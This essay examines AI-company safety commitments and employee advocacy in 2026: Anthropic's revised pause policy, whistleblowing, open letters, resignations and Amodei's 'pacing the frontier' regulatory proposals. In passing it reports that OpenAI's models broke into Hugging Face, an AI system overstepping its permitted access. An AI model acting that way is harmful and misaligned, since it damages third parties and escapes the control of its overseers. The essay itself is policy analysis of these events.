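The main charge against Anthropic is that people relied on its promise. Evan Hubinger, now its alignment science lead, once rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy said when the company would pause, saying the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks this made it socially acceptable to work there. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

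Mowshowitz adds that this had happened before. Many people had understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and some made major life decisions on that basis. The company later did, and supporters learned that it had never strictly promised not to.

Critics also ask what a promise is worth if the company can revise it. This one took a year to undo, and a promise can affect many launches in that time. But the delay came from the company's internal habits, not from the promise's wording.

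The two sides disagree less than it seems. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz approves of announcing the change early instead of quietly breaking the policy later. Neither position conflicts with Karnofsky's claim that the old thresholds did harm.

Karnofsky's first argument is better supported because he saw the pressure on staff himself, though he was also defending his own work. The second is a prediction, and events since then have tested it only roughly. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, and a month later its main rivals were endorsing a slower pace. But this followed an undeniable break-in, while Karnofsky had in mind a danger suggested only by ambiguous test results.

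Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the initial training of its next model. People can still argue about whether those steps were long or costly enough to count.

The revision also hurt staff who had vouched for the policy to friends, recruits and officials. They will find it harder to vouch for the next one, which also makes them less useful to the company as advocates. Before defending a commitment in public, an employee should find out how the company can change it, and mention that along with the promise.

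### Speaking up from inside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organization that is getting worse. Members can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more likely to speak up first. Leaders take complaints more seriously when the people complaining could leave, but if those who care most leave early, the complaints of those who stay are weaker.

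Hirschman also noticed that leaving doesn't always free someone from the harm. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, an AI researcher who resigns can still be harmed by the model.

Objecting internally usually harms an employee the least, but outsiders rarely see whether it worked. At OpenAI it failed at least once, when executives dismissed security warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* published the story midway through Sam Altman's keynote at an OpenAI conference, within hours of the signing of the White House accord. The warnings still made it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

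Staff have the best chance of influencing a revision while it is still a draft. Karnofsky describes a fair amount of discussion inside Anthropic about whether public goals would motivate people as well as the old promise had, but the company still dropped its commitment to pause. Staff who expect to lose the main argument can still ask for something in exchange, such as a notice period for future changes.

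Employees can also report a breach to a regulator when whistleblower law protects them. California's SB 53 protects only some staff, so anyone considering a report needs legal advice first. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

Disclosures most clearly helped the employees who stayed. The complaint by Twitter's former security chief, for example, helped staff who later resisted Elon Musk, because regulators were already investigating the company.

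### Letters from employees

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also wanted protection for employees who went public after other channels had failed.

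Several of these things happened later, though the letter wasn't solely responsible. OpenAI published its policy for staff who raise concerns, and California's SB 53 required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel. But OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from non-disparagement clauses in May, before the letter was published, after *Vox* reported on them. The law came more than a year after the letter, and many other people had lobbied for it. The letter's most likely contribution was a short list of demands that legislators could use.

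Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had more power and made a less direct demand. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

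A junior engineer takes little risk by signing a statement that the chief executive has also signed. But such a statement is a poor way to challenge management, and this one didn't commit any employer to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had a better reason to sign. He said the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government.

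Each signer can now assume that many colleagues share the concern. An OpenAI researcher who wants a slower schedule can also remind Pachocki of what he signed, much as employees quote their leaders' other public statements.

In September Amodei published an essay that used the statement's language and linked to it, so the statement plainly influenced how he described his plan. Its effect on his decision is less certain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for having become convinced: that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

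### Resignations and what followed

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research on the initial training of models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's resignation drew far more attention to this reply, which few people outside the field would otherwise have noticed.

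Four days after the resignation, the leaders of the main AI companies endorsed a slower pace. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that this consensus came after Coxon's warning. The timing suggests he influenced when they spoke, and perhaps how many joined in. He probably had less effect on what they proposed, since Amodei's essay was 3,800 words long and built on concerns from the summer.

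Coxon also didn't get the pause he had called for. Amodei proposed slowing down while continuing to train models. Resigning can draw a lot of attention to a problem, but the person who resigns doesn't get to choose the solution.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. That reply defended what the company was already doing, and it is hard to find any decision that changed because Robinson left. His departure may even have left the remaining staff with less influence, because the person who leads the writing of a company's safety reports has some say over what it admits in public.

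On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a general appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Two months later, it is too early to tell how many people took his advice or what happened to the teams they left.

The case for leaving is strongest for employees whose work mainly speeds the company up or makes it look careful. A safety researcher who has tried for a year to change a decision and failed may do more good at an outside testing organization, where they would have fewer reasons to stay quiet. If many people leave at once, the company also loses skills it can't quickly replace.

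The case for staying is that a commitment needs people inside the company to invoke it, which Karnofsky acknowledges about Anthropic's policy. If those people all left, their replacements might care less.

Hirschman warned about this argument when he wrote about officials who had stayed in the US government during the Vietnam War. He observed that the more harm an organization can do, the more easily people persuade themselves that they must stay to moderate it. They then never resign, and their superiors stop worrying that they might. An advocate can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave and telling someone outside their team.

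People can also refuse to join the company, or leave it for a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice afterward.

This fits Hirschman's idea that people's complaints carry more weight when they can credibly threaten to leave, though Amodei is praising his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. Even so, a safety team could use the same method by asking people who turn down its company's job offers why they did so.

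### From one company's promise to limits on everyone

Commenting on the July statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Many advocates agree. A promise that binds only one company is weakest when a competitor is about to overtake that company, which is also when safety staff are most likely to need the promise. If a rule binds the competitor too, the company loses less by delaying and can no longer use the excuse given for all three revisions.

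Company leaders took up this argument on September 12, 2026. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Elon Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", though his company, SpaceXAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Amodei's September plan had three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only the first on its own. The company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support to be legal. The third was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

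Embedded evaluators could help safety staff without any new law. An employee who thinks a test was inadequate could raise the concern with an evaluator who has seen the same results and doesn't depend on the company for a promotion. How much this helps would depend heavily on whether staff could talk to the evaluators without asking a manager first.

Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law before addressing safety. Staff can quote that to any executive who claims the company can't act until its rivals do.

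On November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. The wait could grow longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

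The company was therefore willing to wait alone for about a sixth to a quarter as long as it would accept if everyone had to wait. The gap roughly measures how much competition weakens a unilateral promise, unless Amodei chose a high figure because he expected legislators to bargain it down. Fourteen days still gives Anthropic's evaluators ten working days with a new model before the company starts using it to help build the next one.

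Such a law faces obstacles. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and may pass a bill. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that the White House may not welcome it. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. China also limits how much American companies will slow down. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their current lead.

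### Whether the limits would serve the companies

VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. VandeHei and Allen took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves or one another. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and suggested another explanation, that the companies may want rules that protect their market position and block new competitors.

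David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had made a similar accusation in September. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to control the rules that govern them.

The companies had other reasons to speak up. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cited experts and former government evaluators who thought the companies were seeking public favor before the midterm elections and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic and OpenAI also hoped to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might reassure investors. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI at the time, and Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone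 else's terms.

Anthropic answered that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's 14-day wait also partly meets Sacks's challenge. But the wait doesn't seem to have hurt the company much with investors, since Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

The contents of the proposals are better evidence than the motives behind them. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield companies that comply from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, except for some narrow limits on state law. But a company worth a trillion dollars can easily afford auditors and resident evaluators, while a smaller developer may not be able to, so a fair law would have to exempt developers whose models are well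 behind the frontier.

Advocates inside these companies can support a joint limit that benefits their employers, as long as it would also stop those employers from doing something they would otherwise do. Advocates should also check which dangers the limit leaves out. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Google dropped its written ban on weapons work in 2025, and none of Amodei's five principles would restore it.
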